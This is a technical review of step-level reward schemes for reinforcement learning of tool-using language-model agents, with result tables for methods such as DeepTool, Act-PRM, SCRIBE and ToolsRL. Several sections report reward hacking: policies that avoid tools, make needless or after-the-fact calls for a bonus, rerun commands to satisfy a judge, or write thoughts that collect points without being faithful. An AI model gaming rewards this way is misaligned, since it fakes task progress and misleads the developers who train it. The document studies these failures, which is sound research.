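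The rule also lowers the reward for a useless call in a successful attempt. When asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe, the policy searched for the word "query", got a page about Quakers, and gave the right answer anyway. An outcome reward would have reinforced that search as much as the answer. The reward model scored the search 1 out of 6, for a reward of 0.17, which is still positive. Its analysis also wrongly accepted the policy's claim that King Diamond, who is Danish, was born in Germany.

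The adjustment had a large effect. The following averages are for a 3B policy on three sets of general questions. The outcome-only figure comes from Xu and colleagues' run of Search-R1, which uses the same search tool but trains only on the final answer.

| How the rewards combine | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw process score at each turn, plus the outcome | 38.4% |
| Outcome only | 42.9% |
| Process scores scaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6% |
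| All process scores added to the final reward | 44.6% |
| r = p + o − 1 at each turn | 49.1% |

Using the raw scores did worse than using no process scores, even though the same reward model gave the best result under the other rule. Over all seven question sets, the method reached 37.5% with the 3B policy, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, and 40.0% with the 7B policy, compared with 37.6%.

It is less clear that accurate judgement of the steps produced these gains. On Xu and colleagues' own test of 2,000 labelled attempts, split almost evenly between good and bad steps, the reward model was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% before fine-tuning and about 50% for guessing. The labels may be noisy, since they come from two language models and a threshold, with people reviewing the disagreements. But some of the improvement could come from the reward model giving 0 to any turn with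 the wrong format, or from tying rewards to the outcome, which adds a strong signal unrelated to the quality of the step.

### Do step rewards beat outcome rewards?

According to *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), the usual ways of training tool-using models either reward only the end of the attempt or combine everything into one score. Xu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 for two well-known objections to separate step rewards: a policy can get better at earning them without getting better at the task, and mixing them with outcome rewards invites reward hacking and makes training unstable.

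The experiments with tools give both objections some support. Ma and colleagues trained a 3B policy with PPO on search questions and report ten ways of adding scores to the outcome reward, counting different weights separately. Only three beat the 32.75% from rewarding final answers alone, and all three used their full reward model, either with a moderate weight or with its scores combined. StepSearch, a rival method that rewards queries for being relevant and bringing in new information, got 30.66%. Ma and colleagues' reward model also did worse than final answers alone when it was trained on only one of its two kinds of label. Labels for whether calls were necessary gave 32.29%, and labels for whether they were well made gave 31.07%. In the second case, the policy made almost four searches per question.

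General-purpose judges did no better in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which tried three of them as the source of process scores. With the 7B policy, the results ranged from 32.6% to 34.9%, all below Search-R1's 37.6%. With the 3B policy, the largest judge slightly beat outcome-only training (33.9% against 32.7%), one matched it and one did worse.

There are decent replies to these objections. Some of the judges' trouble was with formatting, because the two Qwen judges failed to return a score in the required format in up to 30% of cases, and a missing score counts as a low one. The largest judge, with 235 billion parameters, often answered the question instead of grading the step. Training can also be unstable without step rewards. In Xu and colleagues' runs, Search-R1 learned only from final answers and still collapsed or fluctuated badly. The failures that researchers report often involve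 step rewards that are large compared with the outcome reward, which a smaller weight or better normalisation can fix.

Better use of the outcome may achieve as much as step rewards. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* corrects the negative credit for tool calls without scoring any step. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, the method raises all their advantages equally to bring the average to zero. It also compares attempts that used a tool with attempts that answered the same question directly, and favours whichever did better. It then keeps the calls from successful attempts and trains the policy to reproduce them.

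This method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.63% to 33.24% for a 1.5B policy and from 39.90% to 43.51% for a 3B one. A 7B policy gained 3.4 points, and a 1B policy from a different model family gained 1.6. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the 1.5B policy's accuracy by about three points. These gains are mostly larger than those from TRM, but the policies, training problems and benchmarks differ, and nobody has compared the two methods directly. The two methods could also be combined, since shifting all the tool-call advantages by the same amount preserves the differences between calls.

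The argument for scoring steps is strongest for long attempts, but most of the evidence comes from short ones. Ma and colleagues allowed five searches or three programs per attempt and say that reliable supervision of very long attempts remains unsolved. Xu and colleagues allowed two or three turns. Tan and colleagues allowed up to 30 turns, but the version that worked gave the whole attempt a single score.

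*TRACE* (2026) deals with search tasks that take dozens of calls, and it gives credit to each turn without step labels or a strong judge. It estimates the value of the attempt at each tool call, and a turn's credit is the change in value from one call to the next. If the chance of finding the grandfather is 0.3 before the search for the father and 0.75 after it, the search gets 0.45. If the policy then submits the wrong name, the search keeps its credit, and the mistake gets −0.75 because the value falls from 0.75 to 0. Without discounting, the credits add up to the final outcome minus the starting value, here 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so a policy cannot raise its total by adding calls. With TRM's rewards in PPO it can, because every call adds between 0 and 0.05. The paper reports that policies trained with *TRACE* start improving earlier and learn faster than with outcome rewards alone. The credits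 are accurate only if the value estimates are accurate in the middle of long attempts, where PPO's value model tends to fail.

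## Rewarding the written reasoning or only the tool call

Each turn contains a thought and a tool call, and a developer who rewards individual turns can grade the call, the thought or both. In every case, the training update changes the probability of all the tokens the policy wrote in the turn, so a thought can become more probable even if the developer graded only the call.

### How a reward for the call changes the thought

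The policy writes the thought t before the call a, so the probability of the whole turn, given the history h, is a product:

p(t, a | h) = p(t | h) × p(a | t, h)

Suppose the reward depends only on the call, and A is the call's advantage. Leaving aside the clipping in PPO and GRPO, the update for one sampled turn is

A × ∇ log p(t | h) + A × ∇ log p(a | t, h)

where ∇ log p is the change in the network's weights that raises the probability of a piece of text fastest. The same A multiplies both terms, so a good call also raises the probability of the thought before it.

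Over many attempts, training makes a thought more or less likely according to the average advantage of the calls that follow it. Suppose half of the attempts at the question about the grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille start with the thought of finding the man's father, and 80% of these continue with a good search. The other half start with the thought of reading about the family, and 30% of these continue with a good search. If a good search earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.55. The average advantage is then +0.25 for the thought about the father and −0.25 for the thought about the family.

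If both thoughts had led to good searches equally often, each would have averaged zero. Grading calls therefore improves thoughts only to the extent that the calls depend on them. The update also reinforces the thought as a whole, so a false remark about the family's history becomes more probable if it tends to appear next to a useful plan.

It is not obvious that this should produce thinking, since a thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) add thoughts to the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts and collects rewards. They prove that whether thinking emerges depends partly on the policy's starting point, and that a thought is equivalent to improving the policy by one step before acting. Roughly, thinking helps if the policy already tends to act better after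 a thought than without one. They also found that open language models meet their theory's conditions.

### Comparing the call with a reference

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, grade only the call. Their policies solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and the reward for a turn is

r = F × S

F is 1 if the turn has the required format, with a thought followed by code or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. S is the similarity between the policy's action a and a reference action a*:

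S = 2M / (|a| + |a*|)

where |a| and |a*| are the lengths of the two texts and M is the total length of the passages they share. To find M, a program takes the longest stretch that occurs in both texts, then repeats the search to the left and right of it.

The measure looks at the text, not at what the code does. Suppose the reference program is print(8*7). Counting in characters, three alternatives would score as follows:

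| Policy's program | Output | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| print(8*9) | 72 (wrong) | 0.90 |
| print(7*8) | 56 (right) | 0.80 |
| print(56) | 56 (right) | 0.74 |

The same formula covers the final answer, so answering 125 when the reference is 126 would earn 0.67.

Each turn of a reference attempt becomes a separate training example. The policy gets the question and the reference's earlier turns, then writes several versions of the next turn, which GRPO compares. A mistake in one turn therefore can't affect later ones, and no tool needs to run, because the reward only compares text. The disadvantage is that the policy is trained to continue from the reference's earlier turns, but in use it has to continue from its own.

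Two models write the reference attempts. One has access to a worked solution and plans each move, and the other, a reasoning model, turns the plan into a thought and code. To teach recovery from errors, He and colleagues corrupt the code or replace its output with a fake error in 20% of the code steps in the reinforcement-learning data. Unless training leaves out the corrupted programs, a policy would get the highest reward at those steps for reproducing the bug.

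The averages below cover seven question sets, six of them in mathematics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference calls without thoughts | 31.6% | 32.6% |
| Imitating reference thoughts and calls | 43.8% | 46.4% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the calls | 48.6% | 49.4% |

Training the policy to copy the reference thoughts gave the largest improvement, 12 to 14 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3 to 5. The policy first learned to reason like the model that wrote the references, and only then was it free to reason differently.

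The gains from reinforcement learning were also uneven. The 7B model improved from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH500 but fell from 68.1% to 64.0% on another competition set, and the 4B model fell from 35.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. He et al. compare their method with imitation and with other published systems, but not with the same training using a reward that grades the thoughts. Their results show that rewarding tool calls can work without grading the thoughts, but not that leaving the thoughts ungraded is better.

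The thoughts do seem to help later turns. Accuracy rose on all seven sets, for example from 25.8% to 30.0% on AIME 2025, when He and colleagues kept the earlier thoughts in the context instead of passing on only the tool outputs. But when they limited the thoughts to very few tokens, accuracy sometimes dropped below that of the model trained without thoughts.

### Inferring the thoughts behind recorded actions

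Writing reference thoughts by hand takes a lot of work. Collecting a person's actions takes much less, because software can record them while the person works. *On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* describes a method, Act-PRM, that starts from such recordings of successful attempts and has a language model supply the missing thoughts.

Act-PRM treats a thought as a hidden cause of the recorded action. The probability that the model assigns to the recorded action a* is a sum over all the thoughts it might have had first:

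p(a* | h) = Σ p(t | h) × p(a* | t, h)

There are far too many possible thoughts to add up. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for models with hidden causes, gets around this by alternating between two steps:

- **Expectation:** sample some thoughts and estimate how likely each is to lie behind the recorded action. The weight of a thought is proportional to p(t | h) × p(a* | t, h).
- **Maximisation:** train the model to make the heavily weighted thoughts more probable, along with the recorded action after them. The improved model then samples the next thoughts.

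Suppose the recorded action is the search for the father, and the model samples four thoughts. After the first, it would make this search with a probability of 0.8, and after the other three with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 1.6, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. (The factor p(t | h) drops out here because the model already samples probable thoughts more often.)

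A reinforcement-learning update with p(a* | t, h) as the reward weights the thoughts in the same proportions as EM. The developer can therefore run EM with ordinary policy-gradient training, such as PPO or GRPO. Each thought gets its own reward, and nobody has to write or judge the thoughts.

*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to training with ordinary rewards. The reasoning is again the hidden part, but the objective is the expected reward instead of the probability of a recorded action. The paper derives a lower bound on that objective and proves that its version of the two steps improves steadily. This is another way to describe how a reward for an answer or a call shapes the reasoning before it.

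A published set of Act-PRM attempts, *aprm sft thinkact Eact Gact Sact Ract train eval b019*, includes rewards from TextWorld, a text game in which a player searches a maze for an object. In one game, a 4-billion-parameter model had to go west, then north, then pick up a poem. Its three thoughts earned 0.015, 1.0 and 0.963, although the first was sensible and correctly concluded that the player should go west.

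The opening thoughts in two other games from the set also earned only about 0.01, while every later thought in the three games earned at least 0.69. Formatting is one plausible explanation. At the start, the model has no earlier call in its context to copy, so it may give the exact wording of the recorded call a low probability regardless of the thought. If so, the reward partly measures how predictable the call's wording is.

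*On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* reports that, on text games and function-calling tests, models trained to imitate only the recorded actions did much worse than models trained to imitate full reasoning traces. Models trained with Act-PRM did substantially better than those trained on actions alone, and they completed tasks at least as often as those trained on full traces.

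The most surprising result among these methods is that the model's own guesses about the reasoning did at least as well as reasoning supplied with the demonstrations. A thought may be most useful for training if the model can already use it, whoever wrote it.

The result also depends on what the comparison measures. *Act-PRM SFT LoRA checkpoints*, the notes that accompany a set of trained models, describes models trained for customer-service tasks in an online shop, using actions alone, expert thoughts (the "oracle") or inferred thoughts. Its only accuracy figure, 80.3%, measures how often one of the inferred-thought models correctly predicted the next recorded action. A model can predict most actions correctly and still fail many tasks, since one wrong change to an order can make a task fail.

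### Having a model grade the reasoning

Neither DeepTool nor Act-PRM checks whether a thought makes sense. A judge model can, but judges without detailed criteria are inconsistent. According to *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026), such a judge may give flawed reasoning a high score because the final number is right, or penalise a sound strategy for a harmless syntax error.

Their remedy is to give the judge a checklist for each kind of reasoning. A language model first divides existing attempts into subgoals and names the skill each one needs. A clustering program groups similar subgoals, and each group becomes a "skill prototype" that describes the usual pattern, the common mistakes and a scale from 0 to 3. During training, a small model matches each subgoal in a new attempt with a prototype, and GPT-5-mini scores the subgoal using the prototype's checklist. The clustering runs again every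 1,000 training steps to account for changes in the policy. By the end of training, there were 424 groups for mathematics and 503 for tool use.

One prototype covers conclusions drawn from a bound. It gives 3 to a rigorous conclusion, 2 to one with a minor slip, 1 to one with a major gap in the logic, and 0 to a wrong or premature one. For example, if c must be a whole number and the policy concludes that c < 44.75 without adding that c is therefore at most 44, the subgoal scores 2.

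The subgoal scores count for 30% of an attempt's reward and the final answer for 70%. Suppose an attempt's three subgoals score 3, 3 and 2. Weighted equally and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores average 0.89, so the reward is 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 = 0.97 if the final answer is right and 0.27 if it is wrong.

Jiang and Ferraro compared training Qwen3-4B this way with training in which the same judge scored steps without prototypes. They also varied the share of the reward that came from the judge.

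| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Function calling (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% |
| Judge without prototypes | 92.3% | 51.7% | 44.6% |
| Prototypes, 10% of the reward | 92.1% | 51.7% | 33.3% |
| Prototypes, 30% | 95.8% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| Prototypes, 50% | 91.0% | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| Prototypes, 70% | 82.7% | 33.4% | 29.9% |

At 30%, the prototypes gave the best result on all three tests. At every other share, they did worse on function calling than the judge without prototypes, and at 70% the trained model was worse than the untrained one. Jiang and Ferraro compared the shares on the same three tests they used for their main results, so some of the advantage at 30% could come from picking the best of four runs. They didn't try a share below 10%, so their results don't show how much the judge adds to a reward for final answers alone.

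They tested whether grading the reasoning adds anything to training focused on correct function calls. On BFCL, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21.5% before training, 25.2% after training on calls with FunRL, 30.8% with the prototypes alone and 33.4% with both. The combined gain of 11.9 points is close to the sum of the separate gains (13.0), so the two kinds of training seem to fix mostly different mistakes.

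Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, grade the thoughts before and after a tool call, using a separate list for each question. Their policy answers questions about images and can crop an image, search for similar images or search for text. The list, called a Necessary Tool-Evidence Path (NTEP), contains the evidence the question requires. Each entry has a goal, the tool to use and the fact to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the lists from the policy's early attempts, removing unnecessary steps from the successful ones and adding missing steps to the failed ones.

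A judge model then makes two yes-or-no decisions about each call. It decides whether the thought before the call, together with the call itself, aims at a goal on the list, and whether the thought after the result contains the required fact. For a list with N entries, the process reward is

R = (0.5 / N) × (0.7 × facts found + 0.3 × goals aimed at − 0.3 × calls off the list − 0.1 × repeated tries)

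The grandfather question would have two entries, one for the father and one for the father's father. Suppose the policy finds the father and writes down his name, which earns 1 point inside the brackets. Its first search for the father's father has the right goal but returns nothing useful, so it earns 0.3. A second search finds the name and earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The total is 1.9, so R = 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475. An attempt that stops after finding the father gets 0.25.

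A repeated try lowers the reward by 0.1 and adds 0.7 if it succeeds, so it raises the expected reward when its chance of success is above one in seven. The rewards for the process, the final answer and the format are combined into a single score for the attempt, which every token shares under GRPO.

Long and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward, besides the format | Average accuracy | Tool calls per question |
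|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 69.6% | 3.11 |
| Final answer and aiming at goals | 55.5% | 5.36 |
| Full reward | 69.7% | 1.55 |

Rewarding only the intent before the call was worse than not grading thoughts at all. After about 100 training steps, the reward for aiming at goals rose sharply while the reward for right answers collapsed. The policy learned to state useful goals and make calls towards them without using the results. In one case, its first search returned a video game's release date, which was all it needed to answer the question, but it made eight more searches before giving the right answer.

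The full reward halved the number of calls but did not make answers noticeably more accurate than rewarding final answers alone. The comparison is imperfect because the policy trained with only the answer reward learned from about half as many examples. The final policy, trained only on search questions, averaged 70.3%, compared with 68.3% for the best alternative that Long and colleagues tested with the same tools. Each result comes from a single training run, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the final policy is better.

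The quality of the judge model's decisions is also uncertain. In an audit, people agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 cases, but those cases covered its marking of final answers and its labels for finished attempts. The audit did not directly test how well it decides whether a thought aimed at a goal or contained a fact, which are the decisions that matter most here.

### Performance, labels and freedom

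The four methods need different kinds of labels:

| Method | What the reward grades | What it needs beforehand | Work during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTool | The call | Reference attempts written by two models | Comparing two texts |
| Act-PRM | The thought, by how probable it makes the recorded action | Recordings of successful actions | Computing the model's own probabilities |
| SCRIBE | The reasoning and tool use in each subgoal | Skill prototypes and known answers | A judge's score for each subgoal |
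| NTEP | The thoughts before and after a call, and the call | Goals and facts for every question, and known answers | Two kinds of judgement about each call |

Act-PRM takes the least work to label if recordings already exist, and DeepTool probably takes the least compute to train. Using a judge adds much more work. Long and colleagues process 1,024 attempts per training step, so even one or two calls per attempt require thousands of judgements. SCRIBE also repeats its judgements with several versions of the instructions to make the scores more reliable.

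Task performance doesn't settle whether to reward the written reasoning or only the tool call, because the methods were tested with different models, tests and baselines. Nobody seems to have trained the same policy on the same data and changed only whether the reward covers the reasoning. The NTEP experiment comes closest. In it, grading intent alone was harmful, while grading intent and evidence together mainly reduced the number of tool calls.

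The methods also leave the policy different amounts of freedom. Suppose a policy skips the search for the father and looks up the "La Trémoille family tree", which lists the grandfather directly. If the reference query is "father of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille", the shortcut's similarity score under DeepTool would be only 0.33, though the thought before it could take any form. Under NTEP, each call can earn credit for at most one entry in the list, so the shortcut would earn at most 0.25 of a possible 0.5, but a differently worded search for the father would lose nothing. Both penalties arise because the methods use a single reference or list for a question with several good solutions.

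SCRIBE doesn't prescribe a route, so the shortcut could get full marks if a prototype fits it. But it restricts the reasoning more than the other methods do, because a sound argument loses points if it skips a checklist item. Act-PRM leaves the wording of the thought open but fixes the action it must lead to. This is a limitation when the recorded person took a detour, because the model then learns thoughts that justify the detour.

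### Whether the rewarded thoughts are true

A reward for the tool call alone doesn't show that the thought behind it is true. The policy could search for the father because of a false claim about the family, and DeepTool's reward would be the same. The reward also doesn't push the policy towards false thoughts unless they lead to better calls.

In Act-PRM, a high reward means that the recorded action is probable after the thought. But the person who took the action may have had a different reason or acted out of habit. Several incompatible thoughts can also make the same action probable. The search for the father fits both the thought that the policy needs the father's name to find the grandfather and the mistaken thought that the question asks for the father.

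A thought can earn a high reward even if it misdescribes the game. In the TextWorld example, the model wrote, "Now that I've collected the poem, I've successfully completed all steps," before it had picked up the poem. The thought still earned 0.963 because picking up the poem was very likely to come next.

A high probability also doesn't show that the thought contributed to the action. If the only sensible move is to go north, that action may have a probability near 1 after any thought, or after none. Comparing several thoughts for the same action solves this during training, because they all get similar weights and none is favored much. But someone reading a single thought with a reward of 1.0 can't tell whether it mattered.

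Hindsight can make the match between thought and action look even better. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), a model reads a text first and then writes the thoughts that might lie behind it. A thought that simply gives away the text would predict it perfectly, so the method weights each thought by

w = p(thought) × p(text | thought) / q(thought | text)

where p(thought) is the probability of the thought before the model sees the text, and q(thought | text) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a plan has values of 0.02, 0.6 and 0.03, while a thought that gives away the text has 0.001, 1 and 0.1. The plan's weight is 0.4 and the other's is 0.01. This favours thoughts that somebody could have had in advance, but it is still a test of plausibility, and a plausible thought can be the wrong one.

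A policy trained on inferred thoughts writes a similar thought before each of its own calls, and training has made its calls depend on such text. The thought may therefore help produce the policy's call, even though the inferred thoughts it trained on were never the reasons for the person's actions. Act-PRM's results fit this possibility, since training with inferred thoughts beat training on actions alone, but they don't show how much any particular call depends on its thought.

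Grading the thoughts directly provides some checks on their truth. SCRIBE's judge can catch a false step in an argument, and NTEP's judge compares the thought after a call with a fact known to be relevant. A policy that misreads the father's name would lose the 0.7 points for it. But correct statements can still be unfaithful, and direct grading rewards the policy for writing whatever the judge accepts, which may change how much the reasoning reveals. The policy could copy the right fact from the search result into its thought, collect the points, and still answer from what it remembered before the search.

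## Training failures: skipped, needless and malformed tool calls

A policy can sometimes raise its reward by making fewer or more tool calls without getting better at the task. Training can also make the calls so malformed that the software that runs the tools can't read them.

### Skipped calls

When Ma and colleagues pooled all the call scores in a GRPO group, the policy learned to search less, because later calls tend to score lower. The fall in searches per question was uneven:

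| Question sets | All scores pooled | Turn by turn | Fewer searches with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of general questions | 1.97 | 2.50 | 21% |
| Four sets that need several facts | 2.65 | 2.89 | 8% |

The policy cut searches most where one good search is often enough, so some of the lost searches were probably unnecessary. The case was mild, and the policy still searched about twice per question. Normalising each turn separately restored the searches and raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

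A more serious one appears in *S1-VL* (2026), a report by ScienceOne AI on a model that answers questions about scientific images. The model can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image. Its original reward was

R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × economy

The economy score was 1 for an attempt with at most one call and fell with each further call. The consistency score averaged an LLM judge's verdicts on whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. The second check did not apply to attempts without a crop. The policy ended up never using the tool.

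The revised reward gives 0 for economy if there are no calls, halves its weight to 0.1, and adds 0.1 for making at least one call. Suppose that the answer is right, that the reasoning supports it, and that consistency depends on the reasoning alone when there is no crop:

| Attempt | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
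| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the original reward, cropping could only lower the reward of a policy that could already answer the question. The revised reward gives even a useless crop 0.05 more than no crop, which creates a small incentive to crop needlessly.

*S1-VL* reports that with the revised reward, the policy stopped avoiding the tool and rewards became more stable. The training stage that used this reward raised accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, from 86.4% to 91.4%. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the original reward, so it is unclear how much of the stage's gain came from the revision.

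### Needless calls

Ma and colleagues' reward model scores tool calls and learns two labels, necessity and quality. When it had learned either label alone, a 3B policy trained with its scores did worse than one trained with no call scores. The table gives the results by type of question.

| Reward, besides the final answer | General questions | Questions that need several facts | All seven sets | Searches per question |
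|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 25.5% | 32.75% | not given |
| Quality only | 44.7% | 20.9% | 31.07% | 3.96 |
| Necessity only | 42.9% | 24.3% | 32.29% | 2.82 |
| Both | 46.0% | 26.6% | 34.93% | 2.75 |

When only quality is rewarded, every well-worded search earns a reward, whether or not the policy needs the information. The policy averaged between 3.93 and 3.99 searches on every question set, however easy the questions were. This still helped on general questions, but on questions that need several facts, accuracy was 4.6 points lower than with training on final answers alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that the extra searches introduced noise. Irrelevant passages in the context plausibly do more harm when the policy has to connect several facts.

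Using the necessity label alone kept the number of searches down, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with both labels. Since the number of searches was nearly the same, the difference probably comes from the quality of the queries, though the experiment did not measure this directly.

Rewards for matching a reference solution can cause a much larger excess of calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on chemistry questions with a pool of 137 tools. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the policy also made, so an extra call could never lower it. The policy trained with this reward averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions, and gave no answer in 97% of its attempts.

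The fix was to reward the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's calls that match the reference. If the reference has three calls and the policy makes 18, including those three, recall is 1 but F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 18) = 0.29. Dariani and colleagues found that this change alone stopped the excessive calls. It may also lead the policy to miss more of the reference calls, since reinforcement learning in their experiments mainly raised precision and lowered recall.

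*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) keeps a recall reward and subtracts a penalty only when an attempt exceeds a budget of tool calls, which grows with the length of the reference solution. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. Without the extra calls, the reward would penalize reasonable exploration in complex tasks. Long and colleagues deduct only a small amount for repeated tries, which similarly leaves room for a second attempt that is likely to succeed.

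### Calls for show

Some developers add a reward bonus for any tool use, because policies trained only on final answers often don't call tools. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) tested such a bonus on a 7B model that can zoom into an image, rotate or flip it, and draw lines and points on it. The bonus, taken from an earlier system called DeepEyes, is 1 if the answer is right and the attempt contains at least one tool call, and 0 otherwise.

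The policy used tools more, but it often wrote its answer first and called a tool afterwards. These calls can't have contributed to the answer, but they still earn the full bonus because the formula doesn't depend on the order or content of the calls. Dong and colleagues show examples of this but don't report how often it happened.

Other experiments also found that bonuses increased tool use whether or not the tool was needed. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the DeepEyes bonus pushed tool use towards 100% of attempts but barely improved accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that a bonus increased calls both on questions the model could answer without the tool and on those it could not. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-VL, an image model with little prior skill in cropping, and much weaker in its successor Qwen3-VL, which already had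 that skill.

Dong and colleagues replaced the bonus with a method called ToolsRL, which trains in two stages. In the first, the task is to operate the tools correctly, and a program compares each call with a known target:

- **Zooming:** the score depends on how well the selected area covers the object in question. Missing part of the object costs ten times as much as including the same amount of background.
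- **Rotating and flipping:** the score is 1 if the image ends up the right way round and 0 otherwise.
- **Drawing:** the score falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the line or point gets further from its target.

Half of the tool reward depends on the best call in the attempt, and half on the call that the policy names in its answer as the successful one. Rewarding only the best call produced many redundant calls, because extra calls could raise the reward but never lower it, while rewarding only the named call made the policy too cautious to explore. In the second stage, the policy answers ordinary questions with all the tools available, and the reward depends only on the answer and its format.

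The table gives scores out of 100. The last column averages the eleven tests in the comparison.

| Training | Rotated or flipped documents | Shrunken infographics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| Answers and the tool bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| Answers and tool rewards at the same time | 58.1 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Tool rewards first, then answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 67.8 |

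The bonus helped with rotated documents but lowered the average slightly. Combining the detailed tool rewards with the answer reward did even worse, because the policies often went back to reasoning only in text. Only the staged version gave a clear gain. Its policy kept making three to five tool calls per question in the second stage, when calls were no longer rewarded. Training on the answer reward alone produced about one call per question.

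About two thirds of the staged version's lead over answers-only training comes from the two tests in the table, and the first stage included documents rotated the same way. The staged policy may also have had more training, because each stage ran for 200 steps.

When the first stage's training data included documents that were already upright, the policy learned to report that a rotated document's original image was correct instead of fixing it. Removing the upright documents raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the number of calls from 6.98 to 4.26.

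An agent can also make needless calls to satisfy a judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes rewards that depend partly on whether a judge finds that the agent repeatedly fixed its work and tried again. An agent can meet this condition by running the same test command several times. To counter this, programs check for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. They score each step −1 or 0, so the policy cannot gain reward from the checks themselves. According to the paper, this prevents most of the tricks the researchers had commonly observed.

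### Malformed calls

A tool call only works if the model writes it in the right format. Control tokens are special markers in the model's output that mark for the software where a call begins and ends and where the turn is over. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its calls and their effects matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no scores for individual steps.

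With GRPO alone, the 1.5B model's reward suddenly dropped to almost nothing. Stray control tokens first appeared in its ordinary replies. Later, it produced little more than the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn. Hao and colleagues trace this to training that raised the probability of a few control tokens far too much.

This differs from reward hacking, because an empty call earns 0. GRPO may explain why the policy did not recover. Once every attempt in a group fails, the outcome gives no signal, so the update contains almost no information about how to write a valid call.

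The collapse depended on the call format. Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed model on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools. It scored 0% when it had to write calls in the format used in training, but 24.75% in ACEBench's own format, close to the untrained model's 26.00%. The collapsed model could therefore still make simple calls. These results are little evidence about longer tasks, because both models scored 0% on the multi-turn questions in ACEBench's format.

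They then tried several ways of adding correct examples:

- **Imitation first:** the model learns from correct solutions before reinforcement learning starts.
- **Solutions in the group:** one of the eight attempts that GRPO compares is a correct solution.
- **Hints:** two of the eight attempts start from a prompt with a hint, which the update then leaves out.
- **Alternation:** reinforcement learning alternates with imitation of correct solutions to the questions on which every attempt failed.
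- **Alternation with critiques:** the model also learns to write critiques of its attempts, which GPT-5-mini supplies.

| Training | BFCL, 1.5B model | BFCL, 1.7B model | ACEBench, training format, 1.5B | ACEBench, its own format, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50% | 12.50% | 31.6% | 26.00% |
| Imitation only | 16.75% | 20.00% | 24.1% | 0.00% |
| GRPO only | 0.00% | 1.50% | 0.0% | 24.75% |
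| Imitation first | 17.25% | 0.00% | 6.5% | 0.00% |
| Solutions in the group | 1.50% | 0.00% | 23.2% | 25.75% |
| Hints | 0.00% | 0.75% | 0.0% | 22.50% |
| Alternation | 20.00% | 23.25% | 21.6% | 8.75% |
| Alternation with critiques | 25.75% | 19.50% | 25.8% | 12.00% |

(The paper's detailed figures for imitation only with the 1.5B model are inconsistent, so 16.75% is less certain than the rest.)

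Only the two alternating methods prevented the collapse in both models, probably because imitation supplies a signal where every attempt has failed. Imitation before reinforcement learning protected the 1.5B model but not the 1.7B one. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a formatting mismatch in which the 1.7B model's prompts during reinforcement learning contained an empty reasoning section that its imitation data lacked.

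For the 1.7B model, alternation scored only 3.25 points above imitation alone, and adding critiques left the model slightly below imitation alone. On ACEBench, every kind of added supervision did worse than no training, in either format. The models had learned the training format so closely that imitation alone reduced the 1.5B model's score to 0% in a different format. The experiments cover two small models and few training tasks, so larger models may behave differently.

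### What step rewards caused and what they cured

Scores for individual calls caused both failures in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The policy skipped searches when the scores were pooled and made too many when the scores measured only quality. Adding an outcome reward didn't prevent either problem, but a better step reward fixed both.

In the image and chemistry experiments, the faulty rewards applied to whole attempts, and the policy could raise its reward by changing how many calls it made, regardless of what those calls contributed to the answer. ToolsRL is the clearest case of step rewards fixing a failure. Its step rewards taught the policy to use tools it had mostly ignored under an outcome reward, but only when it learned to use them before it was rewarded for answers.

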